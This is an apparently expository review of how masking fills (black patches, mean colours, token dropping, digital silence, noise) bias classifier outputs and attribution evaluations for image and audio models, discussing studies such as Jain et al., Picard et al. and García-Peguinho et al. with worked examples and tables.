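When an analyst covers part of a picture with a black square or a patch of average colour, the classifier receives an image that no camera produced. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain and colleagues measured how classifiers respond to such images. They found that the way an analyst represents missing features systematically skews a model's predictions, and they called this problem missingness bias.

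### Crosswords and mazes

The main experiment compared two ImageNet classifiers of similar size. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the whole grid of pixels, while ViT-S, a vision transformer, cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a set. Jain and colleagues divided each of 10,000 test pictures into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed the patches step by step in three orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S.

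With a random half of the patches painted black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the pictures, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S still classified the picture as "flatworm" or gave a related label such as "sea slug". Once a quarter of a picture was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones.

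A photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the pattern of squares seems to cause the wrong answers. ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the least salient patches were covered first. Jain and colleagues took this as a sign of bias, although a classifier that relied heavily on backgrounds would do the same.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found clearer evidence. They too painted patches black, and they averaged ResNet-50's accuracy from the untouched picture to the fully covered one. The average was 0.34 when they covered the most salient patches first and 0.18 when they covered patches in random order. Lost information cannot explain this difference, because the salient patches matter most for the label and covering them first should have done more damage. The salient patches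 tend to form one connected region, while scattered patches form a maze-like pattern. When Balasubramanian and Feizi switched to a method that stops the network from processing the covered areas, average accuracy was higher with the random order (0.58) than with the most salient patches covered first (0.48).

Jain and colleagues also tried filling the covered areas with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture and a random colour for every pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. Blurring reduced the skew, but people could still roughly make out the subject of a completely blurred picture. The skew was smaller with very large patches. It remained when the researchers covered irregular superpixels, and it appeared in several other convolutional networks. Sridhar and colleagues later proposed keeping the usual fills and correcting the skewed outputs afterwards.

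### What the bias does to an explanation

To find out whether the skew affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same pictures with eight different fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how much the two sets of top-scored patches overlapped. For ResNet-50, the overlap was barely larger than for random maps, so changing the fill from black to yellow would give a largely different explanation of the same decision. The maps for ViT-S necessarily agreed perfectly, because its patches were dropped instead of filled with a colour.

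A removal test covers the patches that a map scores highest and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Each classifier was tested with four kinds of map: its own LIME map, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the answer about equally often. On ViT-S, the classifier's own map changed the most answers and the copy's map came second, while the random map and the ResNet-50 map had little effect.

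The test cannot show that LIME's maps of ResNet-50 are worthless. If almost any small set of black patches changes the model's answer, even a perfect map will look no better than a random one. When the researchers trained a new ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out, the same test did distinguish the new network's own map from the others. But the retrained network is a different model, so its result doesn't show that the original maps are accurate either.

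The comparison between the two classifiers is also weak because it changes both the architecture and the method of removal. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues tested ViT-S with patches painted black. It was still much less skewed than ResNet-50, and dropping the patches reduced the skew further. A good part of ViT-S's advantage therefore comes from its architecture rather than from how patches are removed.

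Training also affects how a network responds to covered patches. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet-50s trained with different recipes. When they covered patches with the average colour, the standard network soon lost confidence in its original answer. The other, whose newer recipe included many kinds of artificially altered pictures, stayed confident in the correct class even when most of the picture was covered. A person therefore can't tell by looking at a covered picture whether it will disrupt a particular network.

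### Dropping a token instead of painting a patch

A vision transformer can process a picture with some patches left out. It first converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content and position. Self-attention layers then update each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, a calculation that works for any number of tokens. To drop a patch, the analyst deletes its token after the model adds the position information and before the first attention layer, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

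A vision transformer can leave out the tokens for the covered part of a picture, so that part adds nothing to the weighted averages in its attention layers. A convolutional network can't do this because its filters need a value at every point on the grid. If the covered part is filled with black, the patch creates sharp edges where it meets the picture and counts as evidence for black objects.

A standard vision transformer receives the full set of tokens for every training picture, so a set of 98 differs from its training inputs, even if the other 98 were removed cleanly. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) treats such partial inputs as lying outside the natural data and warns that predictions on them "may not behave as desired". It recommends training or fine-tuning the model with randomly missing patches.

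Some evidence suggests that the difference is small in practice. Jain and colleagues found that retraining ViT-S with half the tokens missing had little effect on how often it changed its answers. Blücher and colleagues found that dropping tokens and filling in patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had similar effects on a vision transformer's confidence and internal activations. Both results concern standard ImageNet classifiers, and neither rules out that a particular patch's score partly reflects a reaction to unnatural input.

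*Patch n' Pack* (2023) introduced NaViT, a vision transformer whose developers dropped a varying share of the tokens during training to save computation. An auditor who drops tokens when testing such a model gives it a kind of input it was trained on, so the concern about unnatural inputs hardly applies.

Token dropping makes a transformer insensitive to the mask's fill colour, but not necessarily to its shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi expected it to make the model completely insensitive to both, but the remaining tokens carry their positions, which together determine exactly where the gap is. A network could respond to a gap shaped like a pair of sunglasses, although the 16-pixel patches would make the outline coarse.

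*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) builds on the method to look for misleading cues, assuming that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) also builds on it, but removes tokens partway through the network, keeping a random tenth of them. A token's score is the predicted class's average probability when the token is kept minus its average probability when the token is removed. With pruning at the sixth block, 1,000 random draws take about as much computation as 47 full runs of the model. However, earlier blocks have already mixed each patch's information into the other tokens, so deleting a token at that depth doesn't remove everything the network took from the patch.

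Painting over patches also remains common, even for transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tests attributions for a vision transformer by setting its 196 input patches to zero one at a time.

### Rankings that change with the fill

The eight-colour experiment varied the fill used to compute the attribution. Varying the fill in the deletion test raises a related question, because researchers use that test to decide which attribution method to trust.

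In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues compared fills for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along a gradual path from the fill to the real picture. With a blurred fill, the method favoured pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. In deletion tests on 1,000 pictures, attributions made with the blurred fill did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. Sturmfels and colleagues reached no conclusion about which fill was best.

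Picard, Boissin and colleagues, in *Back to the Baseline*, which appeared in December 2025, ran a much larger comparison. They graded more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and repeated the deletion test with different fills. The full set had 11:

- five colours: black, the dataset's mean, its median, the picture's own mean and a random colour
- two kinds of random noise, uniform and normal
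- two kinds of shuffling, which move the covered pixels around the whole picture or within a small area
- two kinds of spectral scrambling, which break the picture into waves and shuffle either their strengths or their alignment.

The ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one fill to another, so a researcher could often make a preferred method win by choosing the right fill. The deletion test was just as unreliable for a vision transformer.

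Picard and colleagues also argue that the problem exists in a model that only computes a weighted sum. Suppose the output is x1 + 3·x2 and the input is x1 = 6, x2 = 1, so the output is 9. Occlusion with zero scores the features 6 and 3, and ranks x1 first. Saliency scores each feature by how sensitive the output is to it, so it returns the weights 1 and 3 and ranks x2 first. The table shows the two outputs after each removal and their sum. A lower sum means a better deletion score.

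| What the test does to a removed feature | x1 first | x2 first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Occlusion |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 8.5 + 7 = 15.5 | 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 | Saliency |
| Adds 0.5 | 9.5 + 11 = 20.5 | 10.5 + 11 = 21.5 | Occlusion |

Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by exactly its zero-fill occlusion score, so in a linear model occlusion always scores best on a zero-fill deletion test. Shifting a feature by a fixed amount in such a model changes the output by an amount that depends only on the feature's weight, not its value.

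The second result in *Back to the Baseline* uses random noise between 0 and 1, which adds 0.5 on average. Picard and colleagues state that saliency is then optimal, but their proof has the order reversed. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest sum. Saliency therefore gets the worst possible score, as the last row shows. It would be optimal if the noise lowered the features on average. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best ranking depends on the fill.

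The choice of fill can also reverse a comparison between models. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested four networks that classify defects on maps of silicon wafers, each with an attribution method suited to its architecture. With a zero fill, a small vision transformer had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.221 against 0.440 for the runner-up. With a blurred fill, its score rose to 0.693, which put it third of four and almost level with the last. Zero marks the background on these maps, which is a reason to prefer it, but the paper still recommends that an audit report include how sensitive the scores are to the fill.

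### Why steady rankings are not enough

Insertion rankings changed much less. For ResNet-50, Picard and colleagues found roughly the same order of methods with every fill they used, which might seem a good reason to prefer the insertion test.

They found a less reassuring explanation for the stability. At each step of both tests, they measured how unusual the altered picture was by its distance from the nearest training picture in the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution pictures, while 80% of the deletion score came from pictures that were not strongly off-distribution.

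The difference arises because deletion starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from pure fill. According to Picard and colleagues, the attributions that do best on insertion are those that move the input away from this unfamiliar kind of image in the fewest steps. Such an attribution may do well with every fill. Agreement between fills then shows that the test measures the same thing each time, but it may be measuring how the network recovers from a strange picture rather than how it recognises an ordinary one. On the vision transformer, the insertion rankings were somewhat less consistent across fills.

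### Removing information without making the picture strange

Picard and colleagues propose that a good fill should remove the information in the covered region and keep the altered picture close to the training data. None of the common fills did both. Those that removed more information also moved the picture further from the training data.

The trade-off between removing information and keeping the picture natural is real for some fills. For instance, shuffling pixels within a small area preserves the area's colours, which may be enough to recognise grass or sky. But Picard and colleagues' measure of removal exaggerates the trade-off, because they infer removal from the fall in the network's raw outputs, before the conversion to probabilities. As in Li and Janson's work on ablation, all constant fills remove the same information, so if black lowers the outputs more than the dataset's mean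 does, the extra fall must be the network's reaction to black. A fill that confuses the network can therefore appear to remove more information than it does.

Their own solution is a fill made for each model. They start with an image whose waves have the average strengths found in the dataset, which helps it resemble a natural picture, and adjust only how the waves line up. The adjustment searches for

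the alignment φ that minimises ‖g(image with alignment φ)‖²

where g(·) is the list of activations that the network passes to its final layer. If these activations all reach zero, the output consists only of the final layer's additive constants and owes nothing to the image. The search produced visibly different images for nine ImageNet models, which supports the view that no single picture looks empty to every network.

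This fill balanced the two measures better than the others did. The comparison is somewhat biased towards it, because zero activations lead almost directly to low outputs and also limit the distance to the nearest training picture. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. Like other fills chosen for their effect when tested alone, this one may not stay neutral next to real content.

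### Forty ways to cover a picture

In 2024, Blücher and colleagues tried to make the rankings agree without relying on a perfect fill. They combined five fills, four superpixel sizes and the two ResNet-50s into 40 occlusion strategies, and used each one to rank six attribution methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet pictures. Removing the most influential parts first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential parts first gave 23.

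To compare the strategies, they covered random parts of a picture, a few more at each step, and averaged the model's probability for the original class over all the steps. They regard a high average as a sign that the model responds reliably to the altered pictures. The choice of fill affected this average far more than the number or shape of the superpixels did. Patches filled in by a diffusion model scored highest. Patches copied from other training pictures scored poorly, even though they came from real photographs, because their content conflicted with the rest of the picture.

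This reliability score is hard to reconcile with the trade-off in *Back to the Baseline*. Picard and colleagues treat a large drop in the outputs as evidence that a fill removes information, while Blücher and colleagues treat a large drop in the original class's probability as evidence that the model is responding unreliably. The two quantities are closely related, so the same fill can look effective in one study and unreliable in the other.

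Their proposed remedy is a measure called symmetric relevance gain, which uses both removal orders:

gain = average output when the least influential parts go first − average output when the most influential go first

The gain is the first average minus the second. A good attribution keeps the first high and the second low, while a random map has a gain of zero. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the gain is 0.3, and it stays 0.3 if a gentler fill raises them to 0.6 and 0.3. The subtraction cancels any effect of the fill that is equal in both orders. It reduced the number of rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring places and low-ranked methods.

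Picard and colleagues tested the same measure with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods and found that the ranking still changed with the fill. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues used too few fills that remove a lot of information. The subtraction could also fail for the simpler reason that it cancels only what the two orders have in common, and a fill's effect may depend on how the covered patches are arranged. Different removal orders produce different arrangements, and in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment, scattered black patches did more harm than a connected block.

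Using both orders is still better than relying on one. In *What Helps---and What Hurts*, the method AGCAM narrowly beats BiCAM on ImageNet when the most important patches are covered first, but BiCAM scores better on the difference between the two orders. The study used only the zero fill, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold with another fill.

### The shape of the hole

Even a perfectly neutral colour leaves an outline when it covers part of a picture. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and the deletion test blacks it out. A classifier retrained on such pictures can use the position of the black region to locate the object and lose no accuracy, so a correct attribution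 gets a bad score.

They describe the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side is the information about the class that a retrained classifier can use. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information the picture provides once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add once the filled picture is known. If the fill makes the mask obvious, as a reserved colour does, the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

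Masks alone can contain a lot of information about a picture's class. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using only masks and no pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full pictures. However, a network that has never trained on masks may not use this information.

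Balasubramanian and Feizi looked for the effect in a fixed ResNet-50. They covered the main object in each picture along its outline and recorded how often the network still named it. As a control, they cut the mask into four quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, which kept the mask's area and colour but destroyed its shape. Moving the quarters exposes parts of the object again, so the raw difference between the two conditions means little. Comparing that difference across masking methods is still useful, because every method covers the same pixels.

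Their alternative method, layer masking, does for convolutional networks what dropping tokens does for transformers. It passes the mask through the network with the picture, and at each layer it extends the visible content slightly past the mask's edge by averaging neighbouring values, which avoids a sharp boundary. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less with black or grey patches than with layer masking. The shape of the patch seems to have helped the network identify the object, and its colour seems to have helped too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

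If a network still predicts "sunglasses" after the sunglasses have been covered, it may be responding to the sunglasses-shaped black patch, but an auditor could easily conclude that it relies on the surrounding face. Other classes produced the opposite mistake. With a black fill, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee-eater as a kite or a vulture. The surroundings might have supported the right answer, but the black patch overrode them, so the network appears to use the surroundings less than it does. Blücher and colleagues later found that, with simple fills, the original class kept a higher probability when the covered regions followed the outlines of objects, which is consistent with the first mistake.

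One remedy is to make the hole harder to detect. Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one), then add a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve for all the missing values together. The correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders was 0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.58 with the new fill. The new fill also brought rankings with and without retraining into close agreement, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. The method needs about 1% as much computation as retraining, and researchers still use it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports it beside the usual insertion and deletion scores because of the risk of leakage.

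Training a network on grey patches doesn't remove the outline of the covered object. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated their test on a ResNet-50 whose training had included pictures with grey patches. This model handled grey areas far better in general, but its accuracy on sunglasses and megaliths still held up suspiciously well after the object was covered.

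## What do audio classifiers respond to when sound is masked?

Most audio classifiers take sound as a spectrogram, a grid of sound strengths with time along one axis and frequency along the other. An analyst can therefore cover part of a recording like part of a photograph. The blank patch still represents a sound, and the classifier may have a label for it.

### What zero means in a spectrogram

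*PANNs* (Kong, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical way of converting sound into input for the convolutional networks of that name. Software cuts the sound wave into short overlapping windows, 100 per second, and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. It then groups the frequencies into 64 bands, with spacing that roughly matches human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each value. A ten-second clip becomes a grid of 1,001 by 64 numbers.

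If an analyst replaces a stretch of sound with zeros before the software takes the logarithm, that stretch has no energy at any frequency. Recordings rarely contain this digital silence because a microphone picks up some noise even in a quiet room. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the software substitutes a tiny floor value. In a copy of the PANNs code on Hugging Face, the floor is 10⁻¹⁰, or 100 decibels below the reference level.

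Kong and colleagues trained their networks on AudioSet, Google's collection of about two million YouTube clips with 527 labels, one of which is "Silence". On its *Silence* page, Google defines the label as no audible sound or only very faint sound, and lists 7,662 clips, about one in 270. Complete silence must be rarer. However, Kong and colleagues padded clips shorter than ten seconds with silence, so their networks did see some silent stretches in training. In other tasks, such as detecting fake speech, silence may itself be evidence.

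A zero inserted after the logarithm does not necessarily represent silence. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* that it may make a quiet passage louder, because logarithmic values can be negative. If the developer has shifted the mean to zero, then zero is the average level, as with pixels. "Zero fill" can therefore mean silence in one study and a moderate sound in another.

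### Outputs when the whole clip is masked

In September 2026, García-Peguinho and colleagues tested three AudioSet classifiers on 1,100 clips, 50 from each of 22 classes such as bagpipes, frying food and thunder. One was the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), which Gong, Chung and Glass (2021) built by adapting a vision transformer to spectrograms. The other two were PANNs that differed only in whether they were trained with SpecAugment, which masks parts of the training clips. AST was also trained with SpecAugment.

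The researchers inserted all three fills before the logarithm, so their zero fill was digital silence. The mean fill held each frequency at its average level for the clip, and the noise fill varied that level at random. For each fill, the table shows the label that most often ranked first when the fill replaced the entire clip, along with that label's mean probability and the number of clips for which it ranked first.

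| Model | Fill | Label | Probability | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | Zero | Silence | 0.608 | 1,100 |
| AST | Mean | Mains hum | 0.691 | 857 |
| AST | Noise | White noise | 0.466 | 969 |
| PANN without SpecAugment | Zero | Silence | 0.327 | 1,100 |
| PANN without SpecAugment | Mean | Buzzer | 0.216 | 273 |
| PANN without SpecAugment | Noise | White noise | 0.342 | 618 |
| PANN with SpecAugment | Zero | Music | 0.187 | 1,100 |
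| PANN with SpecAugment | Mean | Sine wave | 0.512 | 295 |
| PANN with SpecAugment | Noise | Static | 0.229 | 348 |

Most of these labels describe the fill fairly well. Frequencies held at a constant strength make a drone, and mains hum is the low drone of electrical wiring. "Silence" is the right label for a silent clip, whereas an image classifier that labels a half-blackened flatworm "crossword puzzle" is wrong. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes a gradual version of the same effect. As a violin recording became more blurred, an AudioSet model's confidence shifted to a synthesizer, a singing bowl, a sine wave and finally silence.

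On a silent clip, the PANNs trained with and without SpecAugment gave "Music" almost the same probability (0.186 without it), but they differed on "Silence", which got 0.327 without SpecAugment and 0.035 with it. A PANN may simply give "Music" about that probability when it has no evidence. More than 900,000 AudioSet clips carry the label. Kong and colleagues drew the classes about equally often in training, but many classes are instruments whose clips usually carry "Music" as well, so the label would still have been common.

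These outputs show that the classifiers recognise the fills, but not that every attribution made using the fills is wrong. AudioSet models score each label separately, so a rise in "Silence" doesn't automatically lower "Dog". An auditor explaining the label "Dog" needs to know how the fill affects the "Dog" score, which can't be determined from the top label alone.

Another problem with the mean fill is that it preserves part of the recording it replaces. AST's average probability for "Mains hum" was 0.83 when the original clip contained frying food and 0.14 when it contained bagpipes. For owls and heartbeats, the most common top label was "Sine wave". An owl's call concentrates its energy around a few pitches, so averaging it over time leaves something close to a steady tone. García-Peguinho and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effect of the fill itself from the effect of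 what remains of the original clip.

Their standard of neutrality, a probability of 0.5 for every label, also gives odd results here. They measure outputs as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(q / (1 − q))

where q is the probability, so 0.5 becomes zero. By this standard, AST's 0.608 for "Silence" is nearly neutral, with log-odds of 0.44. A probability of 0.001 for "Toothbrush", a label with only tens of training clips, would be far from neutral, at −6.9. Yet 0.001 is a sensible guess about toothbrushes in the absence of evidence, while 0.608 is a very high probability for a label that fewer than 0.4% of clips carry. Label frequencies would make a better reference point, although the balanced sampling in training complicates them too. The finding that the fills aren't all neutral survives this objection. The same model gives different outputs for different fills, so at most one of them can match any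 fixed standard.

### Change along the axis and away from it

García-Peguinho and colleagues studied the partial masks that methods such as LIME and RISE use. They divided each spectrogram into 25 rectangular blocks, kept or filled each block at random, and redrew the boundaries 300 times. This procedure produced 9,600 partial masks per clip, which kept about half of the clip on average. They used the same masks for every fill.

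Each output is a list of 527 log-odds, which they treat as a point in a space with 527 dimensions. The fully masked clip gives one point and the original clip another, and the line between them is the axis. If d is the step from the fully masked output to the original output, and Δ is the step from the fully masked output to the partly masked one, then

on-axis share τ = (Δ · d) / ‖d‖²

off-axis length = ‖Δ − τd‖

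The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖·‖ is the length of a step. An on-axis share of 0 means no progress towards the original output, and 1 means the full distance. The off-axis length is the output's distance from the line.

Suppose there are only two labels, "Dog" and "Rain". Full masking gives log-odds of (0, 0), the original clip gives (4, 0), and a partly masked clip gives (2, 3). Then d = (4, 0) and Δ = (2, 3), so τ = (2 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 16 = 0.5, which means the output for "Dog" has moved halfway to its original value. Subtracting half of d from Δ leaves (0, 3), so the off-axis length is 3. The step's total length is √(2² + 3²) = √13, so the off-axis ratio is 3/√13, or about 0.83. An attribution for "Dog" would include the change of 2 but not the rise of 3 in "Rain".

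Across the real models and fills, the average off-axis ratio ranged from 0.41 to 0.53 for AST and from 0.67 to 0.77 for the two PANNs. These are ratios of lengths, and the on-axis and off-axis parts are at right angles, so the squares of their ratios add up to one. An off-axis ratio of 0.41 therefore goes with an on-axis ratio of about 0.91, and 0.77 goes with about 0.64. In squared length, the off-axis part is roughly 17–59% of the total. García-Peguinho and colleagues describe 41–77% of the output displacement as off-axis, which wrongly suggests that only 23–59% was on-axis. A step in a random direction through 527 dimensions would usually have an off-axis ratio above 0.99.

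### How much of the off-axis change is reaction?

García-Peguinho and colleagues attribute the off-axis change to the fill, but it may also be a correct response to the sound that remains. Suppose a clip has a dog barking in the first half and rain in the second, and an ideal classifier responds to each sound only when it is present. If the fill is neutral, the classifier's scores for dog and rain are (4, 4) on the original clip and (0, 0) when the whole clip is masked. When only the first half is kept, it correctly outputs (4, 0). The on-axis share is then 16/32 = 0.5. The off-axis part is (2, −2), which has length 2.83, so the ratio is 2.83/4, or 0.71. This ratio is inside the range for the PANNs, even though the classifier in the example does not react to the fill.

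In the same example, the output for "Dog" rises by 4, with 2 from the on-axis part and 2 from the off-axis part. This casts doubt on the claim that attribution methods for a single label cannot detect off-axis change. Off-axis change adds nothing to a label's output only if the axis runs along that label, as it did in the first example.

When about 2.5% of a clip was kept and the rest was filled with noise, AST's log-odds for the correct label recovered 52% of the gap between their fully masked and original values. With the mean fill, they recovered 36%. Such a small part of a clip will seldom contain half the evidence for a label, so breaking up a uniform fill probably changes the output by itself. When more than 75% of the clip was kept, noise fill raised the correct label's log-odds above their original value. This may be partly because some of the 22 classes, such as rain, frying food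 and hair dryers, sound rather like noise.

The researchers also looked for a pattern in the off-axis changes. To find how many directions the changes occupy, they used the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one of 526 directions. If the variance is spread evenly over eight directions, the ratio is 8. For the PANN without SpecAugment under zero fill it was 8.4, and a single direction accounted for 32.1% of the variance. That direction hardly changed with the share of the clip that was kept, and its average cosine similarity was 0.95, where 1 means an identical direction. AST's leading directions were similarly stable, but its changes were spread over the equivalent of 13 to 19 directions.

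Because the clips contained sounds as different as dogs and timpani, a shared direction of change is more likely to come from the fill than from what remained of each clip. But label scores also rise and fall together in ordinary recordings, since an instrument usually raises the score for "Music" as well. Comparing these changes with those between unmasked clips would show how much of the pattern can't be explained without the fill.

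García-Peguinho and colleagues suggest that how much a model's straying from the axis affects an attribution method depends on which masks the method weights most. LIME gives more weight to masks that keep most of the clip, which suits AST because it strays least from the axis on those masks. The PANNs stray most when about half the clip is kept. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, suits them better because it gives those masks little weight. RISE weights all masks equally. This advice is useful only to the extent that straying from the axis reflects a reaction to unnatural inputs.

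Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, more directly separate the effect of losing sound from the model's reaction to the blanking. They blanked half of every clip in AudioSet's evaluation set, either as one block or in alternating stretches. They then joined the pieces left by the pattern with the shortest stretches into a five-second clip without gaps. The table shows mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model ranks the clips that carry each label above those that don't. Random guessing scores about 0.005.

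| Input | AST | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 0.411 | 0.382 |
| First 5 seconds blanked | 0.321 | 0.296 |
| Alternate stretches of 1 second blanked | 0.321 | 0.237 |
| Alternate stretches of 0.5 seconds blanked | 0.236 | 0.130 |
| Alternate stretches of 0.25 seconds blanked | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| Alternate stretches of 0.125 seconds blanked | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| The same 0.125-second pieces, joined | 0.293 | 0.266 |

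With the finest gaps, AST's score fell by 0.379, and closing the gaps recovered 0.261 of that. The joined clip contains the same pieces of sound as the gapped one, so at least 69% of the drop came from the gaps rather than the missing sound. This comparison uses the same trained network throughout, unlike the retraining experiment by Hooker and colleagues. The 69% figure applies only to this extreme pattern. A single five-second gap lowered AST's score much less, just as a connected block of black patches disturbed an image classifier less than scattered ones.

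Li and colleagues also blanked only the moments when the labelled sound occurred, in clips for which Google had published exact times. Their four models still scored between 0.18 and 0.20, about half their usual level. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use a lot of context, such as the other workshop sounds around a hammer. That may well be right, but the models could also identify the sound from the gaps. Four short silences at regular intervals show when four hammer blows occurred, much as the outline of a black patch can show that it covers a pair of sunglasses.

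### Training on masked sound

SpecAugment can be used to test whether familiarity with masks reduces a model's reaction to them. *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for speech recognition. During training, it masks a random run of time steps and a random run of frequency bands but leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the network has to learn to answer from the rest. With this training, one network's word error rate fell from 12.9% to 7.7% on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech. The technique is still in use, and *From Masking to Merging* (Park, Ahn and Kim, 2026) speeds up the training of AST by merging some of the patches that SpecAugment masks.

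The two PANNs allow a fairly clean comparison of training with and without SpecAugment because they share the same design and training data. García-Peguinho and colleagues did not include an AST without SpecAugment because it overfitted and performed much worse. Under zero fill, SpecAugment roughly halved the PANNs' variation in off-axis length between masks of the same clip, from 14.6 to 7.5, and greatly reduced the off-axis length when little of the clip was kept. It hardly changed either measure under the mean and noise fills.

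The published PANNs code applies the training masks after a layer that normalises each frequency band, so a zero there represents a level near the band's average, not silence. If the tested networks followed this code, training on average-level gaps made the network steadier on silent gaps but did little for gaps filled with the clip's own average. In that case, the network would not simply have learned to ignore the kind of fill it saw in training. One possible reason for the difference is that the training masks and digital silence both appear as flat blocks in the spectrogram, while the mean fill appears as horizontal stripes and the noise fill as speckles.

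The training masks are also small. The PANNs code uses two gaps of up to 64 time steps each, at most 1.28 seconds in total from a ten-second clip, and two strips of up to eight of the 64 frequency bands each. A clip with half its blocks silenced therefore goes well beyond the masking used to train the PANNs. Gong and colleagues allow larger masks for AST, up to 192 time steps and 48 of 128 bands.

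Training a network with SpecAugment's masks doesn't guarantee that it will be insensitive to silence. SpecAugment may explain why one PANN hardly outputs "Silence" for a silent clip, since a network trained to give the same answer when parts of the input are masked is less likely to treat blank input as evidence. But AST was also trained with SpecAugment, and it gave "Silence" the highest probability of the three networks.

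### Fills in detectors of singing and speech

Mishra and colleagues showed in 2020 that the fill can determine an audio explanation. They studied a convolutional network that takes 1.6 seconds of music and outputs the probability of singing at the midpoint. Their method, SoundLIME, applies LIME to ten segments of the excerpt. They tried filling masked segments with zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average value, and noise.

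In one excerpt, where the network gave singing a probability of 0.915, the three most influential segments were 1, 4 and 3 with the zero fill, but 5, 7 and 8 with the average fill. In six of the eight excerpts the researchers examined closely, no segment was in the top three for all five fills. They drew 70,000 random masks per explanation to keep sampling noise low. Ten segments allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different masks, so for the constant fills they could have eliminated sampling noise by running each mask once.

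To find the best fill, they built test excerpts by inserting three segments of isolated singing among seven instrumental ones, so they knew which segments contained the singing. They kept the 656 excerpts in which the network detected the singing and checked whether SoundLIME's top three segments were the sung ones. They did not test the dataset minimum as a fill, which had given unstable explanations.

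| Fill | All three correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt's average | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Noise | 18% | 80% |
| Excerpt's minimum | 7% | 63% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 18% |

The last row shows the result of picking three of the ten segments at random. Every fill did far better than that, so the explanations contained information about the singing even though the fills disagreed on the details. The excerpt's minimum, which we take as the closest fill to silence, did worst. Zero was probably closer to an average level than to silence, because the network's inputs were normalised. That would explain why its results resembled those of the average fill, although Mishra and colleagues group it with the near-silent fills.

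The test assumes that the network used all three sung segments. The network predicts whether there is singing at the midpoint, so it could reasonably give little weight to a sung segment near the edge, and an explanation that omitted that segment would then be correct. The excerpts were also unlike the training music, in which singers usually have accompaniment. The scores therefore measure how well the explanations match the location of the singing, which may differ from what the network relied on.

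The success of the average fill doesn't contradict AST's strong "Mains hum" response to a mean fill. Mishra and colleagues used a single average for the whole excerpt, not one for each frequency, and their network has no output for hum. A drone that triggers one AudioSet label may have little effect on the probability of singing, so an auditor has to test a fill on the output that the attribution will explain.

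Many speech models take the raw sound wave instead of a spectrogram, which further complicates masking. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2023) silences one spoken word at a time by setting its part of the wave to zero. This abrupt cut can leave traces of its own. Li and colleagues avoided it because it produces spikes at the edges of the gap when software computes the spectrogram.

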